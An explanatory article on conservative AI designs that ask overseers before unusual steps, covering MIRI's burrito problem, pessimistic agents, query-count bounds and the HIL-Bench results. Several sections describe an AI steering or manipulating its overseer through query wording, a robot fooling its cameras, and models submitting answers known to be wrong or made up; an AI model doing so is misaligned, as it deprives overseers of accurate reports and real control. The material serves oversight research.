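# Clarification requests from a conservative AI: how many there would be, whether people can answer them, and whether they steer the overseer

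## What a conservative AI is and why it asks its overseer

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, a conservative AI is one that keeps to goals and plans similar to those people have already approved, and asks a human before trying anything different. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, set out the idea in 2016. They had in mind machines far more capable than any that existed then, and their writing on conservatism contains definitions, thought experiments and open problems, but no experimental results.

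### Task AI

Conservatism is one part of a larger proposal, the task AI, which is an AI built to carry out limited jobs set by people. Much of the early writing on this proposal appeared on Arbital, an online reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote at length. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) contrasts a task AI with a "Sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for an AI that acts on its own judgement in pursuit of long-term goals in the world.

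The hope is that a task AI needs to know less about human values. A Sovereign decides for itself what is worth doing, so it needs something close to a complete account of what people care about. An AI with the job of curing cancer needs to know what a cure is, and that killing the patients or doing other damage along the way does not count as one. The people who set the job have already decided that it is worth doing. Yudkowsky, arguing the point with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the same page, gave the example of an AI that could make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought it more than 50% likely that a Sovereign is much harder to build. Christiano doubted that the limited version was easier. Even on the favourable view, the gain is only a step down from "impossibly difficult"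 to "insanely difficult", as Arbital describes it.

A task AI also has people present while it works, so it can ask them questions before and during the job. This is the advantage that matters most here, but it helps only if the AI recognises that something is unclear.

The AI still has to be told a lot. The running example in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. An AI could fail at this by painting everything pink, in case some of it turns out to be a car. It could use white paint and pink lighting because white paint is cheaper, run over people standing in the way, or build self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car is done. These failures concern side effects and methods, not the meaning of "pink". Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* accordingly counts the user's preferences about both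 as part of what the AI must learn, along with the task. In an early example of the AI asking its overseer, the pink-cars specification also calls for it to query the user before it develops any new technology or takes over any new resources for the job.

Nobody can write all those preferences down. Conservatism is an attempt to convey them through examples.

### The burrito problem

A conservative concept is a simple rule that covers the approved examples and as little else as possible. Yudkowsky introduces the idea in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* with a guessing game about numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a very simple rule that fits these answers, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power 999, which share little with the examples except being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as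 simple and admits nine numbers. "All primes between 3 and 19" is a little more complicated and admits seven. A list of the four examples is too narrow, because it is no longer a simple rule and admits nothing new.

The burrito problem applies this to a physical object. The AI has to make something that really is a burrito and is safe to eat. Suppose people show it five burritos and five other things and ask for a sixth burrito. The simplest rule separating the two groups will contain nothing about poison, since none of the ten objects was poisoned. If people add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a bad example, the AI might learn to avoid botulinum but use ricin instead. If they add ricin to the bad examples, the AI could still use radioactive iodine-131. To make the simplest rule safe, they would have to think beforehand of every poison and every other way a burrito could be harmful.

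A conservative concept starts from the good examples. The five approved burritos contain no botulinum, ricin or iodine-131, or any poison that people failed to think of. A rule that allows only burritos much like these excludes all of those poisons without naming any. The rule must still be loose enough to allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its exact molecules.

An AI might choose ricin if it searches hard for the best way to satisfy a rule. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a MIRI research agenda, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables in a situation will often push the others to extreme values. The paper's own example is an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must now make screwdrivers.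 Very tiny ones may satisfy the learned rule and cost less to produce. Training on labelled examples gives weak protection, because the cases that matter once the AI starts to search are strange ones that are rare in the training set.

One reader of the Arbital text proposed to write conservatism as an ordinary formula for training a classifier, with λ setting the weight on simplicity:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity penalty)

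The penalty here for accepting a non-burrito is a hundred times the penalty for rejecting a real burrito. This captures the caution but not the main difficulty, which is that the false positive rate comes from labelled examples. If none of them is a poisoned burrito, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos isn't penalized for it. According to a reply in the same discussion, the examples may also be ambiguous in ways their makers don't know about, so the AI has to stay very near the approved cases and can't rely on having worked out what people meant.

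The rule also has to cover burritos themselves, not images of them, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical to a camera. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary drawn around whatever caused the image. A comment on Arbital's list of open problems relays a small real example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, at a point where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

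Researchers disagree about whether conservative concepts need separate treatment. Christiano (2016), in *To me, the most natural way*, a comment on the burrito problem, suggested that the AI should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like thing it can. A reply on Arbital objects that if the good examples were fresh burritos and the bad ones stale, the object most certain to qualify could lie absurdly far along whatever dimension separates fresh from stale. The reply concedes that an AI with enough rival hypotheses in mind might behave conservatively anyway. Taylor and colleagues want a concept that is neither as simple as possible nor as narrow as possible, but they say it is unclear whether the concepts that match this intuition form a natural kind.

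### Avoiding unusual steps and flagging them

Conservative planning extends the idea from what the AI makes to how it makes it. The AI prefers plans whose steps resemble plans already approved, or the usual ways of bringing about the result. The planner is the part of an AI that produces plans and decides whether to act or ask. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients at a shop and cook them. Other things being equal, it would not design microscopic machines to assemble the burrito, even if the result were identical. In another of Yudkowsky's examples on Arbital, an AI that can fly watches human players run around in a video game and then moves a box across a room. If it moves the box on foot because the players moved that way, it has planned conservatively.

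Conservative planning gives some protection against mistakes elsewhere in the AI's design. Suppose people have also told the AI to keep its side effects small, but a loophole in their measure of side effects lets the pink-cars job grow into turning all matter within reach into pink cars. That plan will include a step like taking stars apart for material. No approved plan contains anything like that step, so a conservative planner would not carry it out automatically.

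There are two ways to build such a planner. In an avoiding design, the planner looks for a plan with few or no unusual steps. In a flagging design, it looks for the best plan it can find, marks the unusual steps, and asks the user to check them before it acts. This is a query, or clarification request, in which the planner stops and asks the overseer (the person or group who answers) about a goal, a plan or a step.

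A flagging design can propose a good unfamiliar plan and let people decide whether to use it. An avoiding design sounds safer and spares people the questions, but the familiar plan is sometimes worse in ways they care about. Yudkowsky imagines that no other plan has as small an impact and as few side effects as building the burrito with a nanomachine. He doesn't explain how this could happen, and for a burrito it is hard to think of an explanation. For larger jobs, it is easy to see how an unfamiliar plan could be better. Nobody has an approved plan for curing cancer in general, so any plan that works will contain steps unlike those of earlier plans, and a planner confined to familiar steps may have nothing to offer.

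An AI may also ask its overseer about side effects directly. Taylor and colleagues consider an AI told to build a house for its operator while changing the world as little as possible. Living in the house would affect the operator's career and the local economy, and these effects count as changes. The AI could therefore improve its score by finishing the house and keeping him out of it. None of the formulas that Taylor and colleagues discuss cleanly separates wanted effects from unwanted ones, and one of their suggestions is to have the AI ask the operator about possible effects.

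Yudkowsky also suggests flagging as a safeguard for conservatism itself. If people rely on conservatism to stop a very powerful search from reaching dangerous plans, the search may find a dangerous plan that technically counts as conservative, just as it might find a loophole in any other constraint. Referring doubtful steps to a human adds a check, but a limited one, because the planner would classify such a plan as ordinary and so wouldn't flag it.

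### The problems with user checking

Yudkowsky proposes that the planner refer its unusual steps to the user, and adds on Arbital that this would have "the standard problems with user checking", which he does not explain there. Arbital's one-line summary of a separate page, *user querying*, lists two of these problems, prioritising what to ask and not manipulating the user, and ends with "etc". The page itself contains eight questions about an AI that checks potentially bad things with a person.

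A conservative AI's test for potentially bad steps has to be broad, or it will miss some, but a broad test flags more than the overseer has time to check. In an example with invented numbers, the overseer has time to check the top 1,000 items, but the AI ranks items so poorly that one time in ten a truly bad item is not among them. An overseer could therefore answer every query correctly and still let a harmful step through without seeing it.

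Others concern the answers. The overseer has to be able to tell which flagged things are actually bad, so the AI must explain what it flagged and why. This may be impossible for some plans. *User querying* compares it to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, trying to explain to a person why a certain move is bad. A Go professional has much the same trouble explaining a move to an amateur. If the overseer just trusts the AI's account, the query achieves nothing, and people might as well tell the AI to leave potentially bad things alone.

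The remaining worries are about influence on the overseer, and the mildest version of the problem requires no deception. Suppose that each time the overseer rejects a plan, the planner learns to avoid similar plans and proposes the next best one. After enough rounds, the remaining plans include the harmful ones that the overseer fails to recognise as harmful. Even if every question and answer is honest, the process amounts to a search for the overseer's blind spot.

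A stronger version comes from the AI's goal. Yudkowsky observes in *User manipulation* that a task AI which takes instructions will, by default, predict more success when it receives easier ones. In *User maximization*, dated March 2016, he traces this to the form of the objective. Suppose an AI chooses its policy π to maximise the probability of carrying out the user's instructions, I. If I is fixed before the AI begins to choose, the AI can raise that probability only by doing the job better. If the AI talks to the user along the way, I depends on π, and the AI can also raise the probability by choosing a π that leads the user to ask for something easier. Manipulation can therefore arise without anyone programming it, because the user's instructions are part of the quantity being maximised.

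The same reasoning applies to a planner that needs approval to use its nanomachine. If it scores its options by how likely the task is to succeed, and those options include how to word the query, wordings that win approval will score higher than wordings that inform. A later text, *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, argues that explanation itself is dangerous when no human can follow the AI's plan, because the AI would be sending its operators words to produce particular brain states. It prefers an AI that plans in concepts close to its operators' own, so that they can read the plan directly.

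This argument does not establish how large any of these effects would be. That depends on how many queries a conservative planner would send when the plans worth having are new, and on how reliable the overseer's answers would be, particularly about plans the overseer only half understands. It also depends on whether the planner's questions would steer the overseer, meaning that their choice, order or wording would change the overseer's answers, whether or not anyone intends it.

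## What makes the planner ask

A trigger rule is the test a planner uses to decide whether to ask or to act. It determines how many queries reach the overseer and which harmful steps the planner takes without asking. The test can depend on how far a case is from approved cases, whether the rules that fit the data give different results for it, how badly it might turn out, or whether an answer would be worth the trouble of asking.

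The guessing game from Arbital is small enough to work through by hand under each test. The overseer has approved 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejected 4, 14 and 28. Suppose the planner considers four rules that fit these answers: all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, all primes, and primes from 3 to 19. The planner has to propose more numbers that belong to the category.

### Distance from approved cases

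The simplest trigger rule needs a list of approved cases and a way to measure how different two cases are. The planner acts if the new case is within some threshold distance of an approved one, and otherwise asks. This is close to Arbital's flagging design.

Suppose the planner measures distance by subtraction and uses a threshold of 2. It accepts 7, which is two away from 5, and asks about 9 and 23, which are each four away from the nearest approved number. It accepts 21, which is two away from 19, although three of the four candidate rules exclude it. It also accepts 6, 12, 18 and 20, although every approved number is odd and every rejected one is even. Without a separate check, it also accepts 4 and 14, which the overseer has already rejected.

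A stricter threshold makes this worse. At a threshold of 1, the planner still accepts 6 but now asks about 7. The feature causes this, because subtraction ignores whether a number is odd or even. If the planner looked only at whether a number is odd, every odd number would exactly match an approved one, and it would never ask about one.

Whether a plan counts as novel, and so how many queries the planner makes, depends on the features someone chose for comparing plans. For example, a burrito laced with ricin can match an approved burrito in weight, shape and temperature, so a planner that measures only those features won't ask about it. A planner that compares burritos molecule by molecule will ask about every one, because no two are alike.

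A threshold of zero would mean repeating only what people have already approved. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that takes an action only if it has seen a mentor take that action in the same state. The mentor stands in for the overseer and shows what it would do when the agent asks. They think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex one, the agent hardly ever meets the same state twice, so it would have to ask almost all the time. If the environment also changes, an action that was safe when the mentor took it may no longer be safe, and the agent would repeat it without asking.

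### Disagreement among rules that fit

The planner can keep every candidate rule that fits the answers so far and ask whenever those rules disagree, instead of measuring distance. Arbital lists a version of this as an open problem called "identifying ambiguous inductions". An induction is ambiguous when more than one simple concept fits the data, even if one is much simpler than the rest.

In Arbital's example, a learner is given photographs of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and of empty forest, all taken on cloudy days. The intended concept could be tanks, sunny days or bright images. Brightness is by far the simplest, so a learner that just prefers simple explanations would settle on it. Arbital proposes that the learner notice the alternatives and check with the user. A photograph of empty forest in sunshine would be useful to ask about, because the concepts classify it differently.

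In the number game, all four rules accept 7 and all four reject 6, so the planner decides both without asking. It asks about 9, which is odd but not prime. It also asks about 23, which is odd and prime but above 19, and about 21, which passed the distance test.

The answers narrow the list. If the overseer rejects 9, that eliminates both rules about odd numbers, and the planner no longer needs to ask about 15, 21 or 25. It is still unsure about 2 and primes above 19. An answer about 23 would settle both, since it would leave only one of the two prime rules.

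In 2008 the computer scientists Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh gave this kind of learning a formal definition, which they called "knows what it knows", or KWIK. Cases arrive one at a time. For each, the learner must either make a prediction or output the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know", after which it observes the correct answer, possibly with some noise. A KWIK learner has to meet two conditions:

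- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes is within ε of the correct value.
- The number of times it outputs ⊥ stays below a bound that grows only polynomially as the problem gets larger or ε and δ get smaller.

A learner that always outputs ⊥ meets only the accuracy condition, and one that always guesses meets only the limit on asking. The disagreement test meets both conditions when the list of rules is finite and the yes-or-no answers are truthful, because each query removes at least one rule from the list.

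This guarantee assumes that the correct rule is on the planner's list. Suppose the overseer had in mind numbers ending in 3, 5 or 9. That rule fits all seven of the overseer's answers, but it isn't on the list. The four rules on the list all wrongly accept 7, 11 and 17, so the planner proposes those numbers without asking.

The planner could guard against this by admitting more rules, but then it has to ask more often. The overseer has not yet judged 23 of the numbers from 1 to 30. With the original four rules, the planner accepts three of these, rejects eleven and is unsure about nine. If it also admits the rule "only these four numbers", it can no longer accept 7, 11 or 17, so it is unsure about twelve. If it then admits "everything except 4, 14 and 28", it is unsure about all 23. A planner that admits every conceivable rule has no grounds for deciding any new case.

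Arbital avoids the extreme by counting only simple concepts. Someone has to decide which concepts count as simple, since this cannot be determined from the data. That choice sets the number of queries under the disagreement test, just as the choice of features does under the distance test.

### Pessimism about what might happen

Under the disagreement test, an unlikely rule can trigger a query as easily as a likely one, and it doesn't matter how bad a mistake would be. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes both into account. It learns from rewards between 0 and 1 and has a large collection of world-models, each a hypothesis about what its actions will lead to. It updates the probability of each model as evidence comes in.

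At every step, the planner ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, say 95%. It then looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest worst-case value across those models. This value is called Y.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward X that this mentor would earn in this world. Z is a random positive margin. The agent hands the next action to the mentor if

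X > Y + Z, or Y = 0.

So it asks when the mentor might do much better, or when its own best policy could turn out to be worthless.

A one-step version of the number game shows what β does. Suppose the planner gives 40% to "all odd numbers", 30% to "all primes", 20% to "odd from 3 to 19" and 10% to "primes from 3 to 19". A number in the category earns 1 and any other number earns 0. With β at 0.85, the planner keeps the first three rules. If it can choose any number, it puts forward 7, which earns 1 under all three, and it doesn't need to ask about 9. If 9 and 23 are the only numbers on offer, the planner defers, because 9 earns 0 under "all primes" and 23 earns 0 under "odd from 3 to 19". With β at 0.6, it keeps only "all odd numbers" and "all primes". Since 23 fits both, the planner puts it forward without asking.

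Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, their agent earns at least as much as the mentor and the probability that it asks goes to zero. They also prove that if β is high enough, then with high probability the agent never causes an unprecedented event, one that has never happened in its history, unless the mentor has caused it first.

For any event E, the proof uses a world-model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, observations fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model, which assigns zero value to any policy that causes E immediately. The agent therefore chooses another policy or defers. Nobody has to describe E or know that it is bad, so the result also covers failures that the designers never thought of.

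The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the weight it gave the gloomy model at the start. If that weight was one in a million, guaranteeing a 99% chance that the agent never breaks the precedent requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Designers can't calculate the weight for an event they haven't imagined, so they can't know whether they have set β high enough. A long initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because the agent would then start acting for itself with more weight on the true model of the world.

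These results hold only if the agent's collection includes the true world and the mentor's actual policy. For the safety result, the collection must also contain every world-model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and a program must be able to detect E within similar limits. The performance results describe the long run and don't show how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. The agent is also intractable, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful version. They hope that approximations will keep some of its properties.

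Even an ideal pessimistic agent can repeat something harmful that the mentor has done, because the theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. The agent can also take familiar actions in unfamiliar proportions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. This is harmless with coins, but it shows that pessimism does not make the agent a copy of the mentor.

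*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler design. The actual rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts by believing they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

Their agent hands control to a mentor in two situations. The first is a safety trigger, which fires when the agent's estimate of its future value falls to −1 or below. This happens if the agent gives a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to being stuck at −L from then on. With L at 99, a 2% chance is enough. In the number game, a planner about to leave the range 3 to 19 would hand over control if it saw a 2% chance that it would lose all future approval by leaving. The second trigger fires at random, less often over time. In the version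 that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, its probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, and each time it fires, a mentor takes over for a stretch of steps.

The agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. Ebtekar and Cohen give a rate for this, which the 2020 paper does not. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never triggers a given event before a mentor does. The L required doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so the protection is strongest against catastrophes that are simple to describe.

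A mentor in either design only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. This is much easier than the job Arbital gives to an overseer checking flagged steps. But the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot achieve an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, which matters for a task like curing cancer. Their agent is also not computable, and it might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor taking over later may be unable to stop.

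### Value of information

Under the remaining trigger rule, the planner estimates how well it would do if it acted now and how well it would do, on average, if it heard the answer first. The difference is the value of the information. The planner sends the query if that value outweighs the drawbacks of asking, such as taking up the overseer's time.

Suppose that, with the same invented probabilities as before, a correct number scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and an omitted one scores 0. The planner gives 9 a 60% chance of belonging to the category. If it submits 9 without asking, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks first, it submits 9 only when the overseer approves, so its expected score is 0.6. Asking therefore raises the expected score by 0.4. For 23, which has a 70% chance, the gain is 0.3. If each query lowers the score by 0.35, the planner asks about 9 and submits 23 without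 asking, although the disagreement test would have made it ask about both.

This test uses the overseer's time well if the probabilities and the stakes are right. But the planner supplies both itself, so it can stop asking because it is confident, even when it is wrong. Suppose it prefers simple rules so strongly that it gives 97% to "all odd numbers" and 1% to each of the others. An answer about 9 is then worth only 0.02, so even a query that takes little of the overseer's time isn't worthwhile. If the overseer meant primes, the planner will submit 9, then 15, 21 and 25, without asking about any of them.

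Higher stakes can make asking worthwhile again. If a wrong number lost 100 instead of 1, the planner would not submit 9 on a 98% chance of being right, and an answer would be worth 0.98. But the planner has to know that the loss would be large. A planner that has never learned that poison matters would expect no loss from a poisoned burrito, so it would see no value in asking.

Ebtekar and Cohen cite a related result by Jan Leike and Hutter about agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that acts optimally given its own beliefs may never learn to act optimally in the real world, even with unlimited time. If it believes exploring isn't worthwhile, it doesn't explore, so it never finds out it was wrong. The random trigger in Golden Handcuffs addresses this by handing control to a mentor even when the agent sees no reason to.

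### How well present agents judge when to ask

Current AI agents are language models that can use tools, and they are not built around any of these tests. If one of the tools lets the model ask a person a question, the model decides when to use it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published in April 2026 by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, measures how well models make that decision.

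It contains 300 tasks, half of them software engineering problems and half requests to write a SQL database query. Trained annotators took tasks from existing benchmarks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each, 1,131 in total. Some gaps are missing values. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a quick stop must be. Others are ambiguous or contradictory requests. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess.

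The agent finds most of the gaps only after it starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests without access to the databases, it asked about 11% of the gaps. With access, it asked about 61% of them. A planner that asks all its questions before it starts would miss most of what it needs to know.

A language model, rather than a person, answers the questions. It compares each one with the list of gaps and returns the missing information if the question is specific enough. Otherwise it replies only that the question is irrelevant. According to Scale AI's project web page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents' instructions mention a knowledgeable human collaborator and tell them to ask about anything they cannot work out from their surroundings. A failure to ask is therefore not due to a lack of permission.

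With all the information supplied at the start, four leading models solved 86–91% of the SQL tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5–39% and 1–9%. Trinh and colleagues also give results for a larger group of ten models, with both kinds of task combined:

| Model | Tasks solved | Questions that targeted a gap | Gaps asked about |
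|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% |
| Grok-4.20 | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7% | 41% | 12% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% |

The order near the top means little because Scale AI gives margins of about five percentage points either way for several of these models. Most of the developers have since released newer models.

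The share of tasks solved makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, and these chances are independent, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to the 39% of SQL tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved. The last column is a better guide to the models' judgement, though even the best model missed nearly half the gaps by that measure.

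GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per SQL task, although the average task had four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked between six and seven, most of them off target. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the problem and carried on regardless. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures, which included 20 SQL attempts in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of them, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it could have asked for help. A trigger rule has to turn uncertainty into a query, which did not happen in these 8 cases.

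Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by giving it a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. This is a value-of-information rule in which the researchers set the rewards and penalties. Leaving the bonus aside, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. On tasks held back from training, the trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on SQL also improved its questions on software tasks, and training on software tasks improved its questions on SQL, so it had learned something more general than where the gaps in one kind of task tend to be. However, annotators had planted all of these gaps and recorded a correct answer for each, so the results don't show whether the same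 training would help a model recognise a harmful step in a plan that nobody had assessed.

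## How many questions novel plans generate

A conservative planner will ask many questions at first, because people have approved few plans, and it should ask fewer as the answers build up. How many fewer depends on what it can learn from each answer about later cases. Learning theorists have worked out limits on the number of queries under various assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents the model closest to a conservative AI, in which agents have to avoid irreparable harm while they are still learning.

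### Getting through every step

At each of T steps, the agent receives an input of n numbers, one for each feature of its situation. It then either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor always follows the same policy, which may be imperfect.

Each action's payoff is the chance that the agent gets through that step without a catastrophe, provided there hasn't been one already. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole job without one, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

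Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the job minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the query rate, the share of steps on which the agent asks, to approach zero as jobs get longer. Most learning theory is more lenient about regret, letting total loss keep growing as long as the average loss per step shrinks. An agent that caused one catastrophe in a million steps could meet that standard.

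The agent never observes its payoffs. In practice nobody sees that an action carried a 2% risk of disaster, only whether disaster followed. Everything the agent learns therefore comes from the mentor, and it needs some way to apply an answer to cases it hasn't asked about. For this, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did for a different input x′, its payoff differs from the one the mentor would have got at x by at most

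L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. Advice is nearly as good for a very similar case and may be worthless for a distant one.

Whether this assumption holds depends on the features. If they leave out poison, a safe burrito and one laced with ricin can be at distance zero. If the mentor would serve the safe burrito and throw the poisoned one away, the assumption falsely implies that serving the poisoned burrito is exactly as safe as throwing it away.

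### Why asking less often can end in catastrophe

Local generalization alone does not make it safe for an agent to ask questions less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose query rate falls towards zero has regret that rises towards 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof constructs a problem in which each answer is informative only about nearby inputs. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe throughout it. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and gets more dangerous towards the middle, as quickly as L permits. Both actions are safe at every edge, so the safe action can switch from one section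 to the next without violating local generalization, and a query in one section reveals nothing about any other.

Suppose L is 1, the job has a million steps, and the agent asks 10,000 times. If there are 20,000 sections, the agent never asks about at least half of them. About half of the inputs fall in those sections, where the agent can only guess, and about half of its guesses are wrong. That makes about 250,000 wrong actions. The average risk per wrong action is only 1 in 80,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 4%.

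With 200,000 sections and 100,000 queries, the agent survives roughly three times in four. With 2,000 sections and 1,000 queries, which is all the overseer in Arbital's example had time for, its chance of surviving is below one in a trillion.

The sections can't be too small, because a wrong action in a tiny section is almost harmless. With a million sections, an agent that chose wrongly at every step would still survive at least 61% of the time. The proof therefore uses more sections than there are queries but far fewer than there are steps. Such a number always exists if the query rate shrinks towards zero, but it may not if the agent keeps asking at a constant rate.

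Choosing better when to ask doesn't get around this, because the theorem holds even if the agent knows L and sees the full list of inputs in advance. For plans, a section is a family of methods that the agent can learn nothing about from experience with other families. The theorem doesn't show that real plans divide this way, but it does mean that, without a further assumption, similarity between cases can't justify asking less and less.

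### An agent that gradually stops asking

Plaut and colleagues' positive result also assumes a limit on how varied the mentor's policy can be. They measure this by the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which each possible combination of answers is produced by some rule in the class. For example, the class of rules of the form "accept everything above some cut-off" has a VC dimension of 1. For any single number, one rule accepts it and another rejects it, but no rule accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. In the construction with independent sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as the job gets longer.

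Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that the class is learnable in one of two senses:

- It has a finite VC dimension, d, and the inputs are spread out. A number σ sets how far they may bunch together: no region can be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely.
- It has a finite Littlestone dimension, also written d. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs one at a time can force on the best possible learner. It is a stricter condition. The cut-off rules fail it, because the opponent can keep picking numbers from the gap in which the cut-off might still lie.

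Their algorithm mostly follows a learned policy and asks when an input is far from those it has already asked about. At each step, it does three things:

1. It picks a policy from a weighted list that approximates the known class.
2. With a fixed probability, it queries the mentor as a random check, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. It looks through past queries for inputs at which the mentor took the action its chosen policy now proposes. If even the nearest of these is beyond a set threshold, it queries the mentor instead of acting.

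The last step is a distance test like the one described earlier, except that a past case counts only if the mentor took the action now under consideration. The random checks limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance test limits the damage from each departure to L times the threshold. Plaut and colleagues choose the settings so that the number of departures times the damage from each goes to zero as T grows.

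The algorithm doesn't need to know L or what the features are, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest relevant query. But local generalization must hold. Without it, a single departure could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that the problem becomes impossible again even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

The expected number of queries is at most of the order of

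T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ),

where D, the diameter, is the largest distance between any two inputs the agent meets. Under the Littlestone condition, σ drops out.

For a job of a million steps, the first factor is about 100,000 queries with one feature, 250,000 with two and 720,000 with ten. These figures leave out constants and everything in the brackets. They show that the upper bound rises steeply with the number of features, but they are not a prediction of how many queries an agent would send.

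Most of that first factor comes from the random checks. At the settings in the theorem, an agent with one feature makes a random check on 10% of steps in a million-step job, and an agent with ten features makes one on 72% of steps, however familiar the inputs are. The rate falls as the job gets longer, but with ten features the job would have to run for 10^42 steps before the rate fell to 10%.

Safety also improves slowly. After a million steps, the corresponding factor in the regret bound is 0.01 with one feature and 0.52 with ten. The bound multiplies this factor by other terms, including a log T of about 14, so it offers little assurance with ten features.

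### When the planner keeps inventing methods

The diameter term limits how often the distance test can lead to a query. Each query covers a small neighbourhood around its input, so if all inputs lie within a bounded region, the neighbourhoods eventually fill it and new inputs land near old ones. With one feature and a million steps, the threshold is 0.0001, so a range of length 1 contains about 10,000 neighbourhoods. Doubling the diameter doubles the number of neighbourhoods with one feature, quadruples it with two and multiplies it by 1,024 with ten.

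The query rate therefore falls because new cases come to resemble old ones, not because the agent gets better at recognising that something unfamiliar is safe. If it keeps meeting cases outside the earlier range, the diameter D grows along with T. With one feature, this part of the bound is proportional to T^(2/3) × D, so it shrinks as a share of all steps only if D grows more slowly than the cube root of T. For example, a job a thousand times as long would have to cover less than ten times the range. If every new case were further than the threshold from all earlier ones, the agent would ask at every step.

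The diameter can overstate the burden because it measures the whole span of the inputs, including regions that contain no inputs. Two tight clusters of plans far apart would produce a large diameter but few queries. The burden depends on how many separate neighbourhoods the planner enters. A planner that makes burritos for years will enter a limited number, while one that works on cancer and abandons each failed method for a new kind will keep entering more. Work like cancer research is where people would want a planner capable of novel plans.

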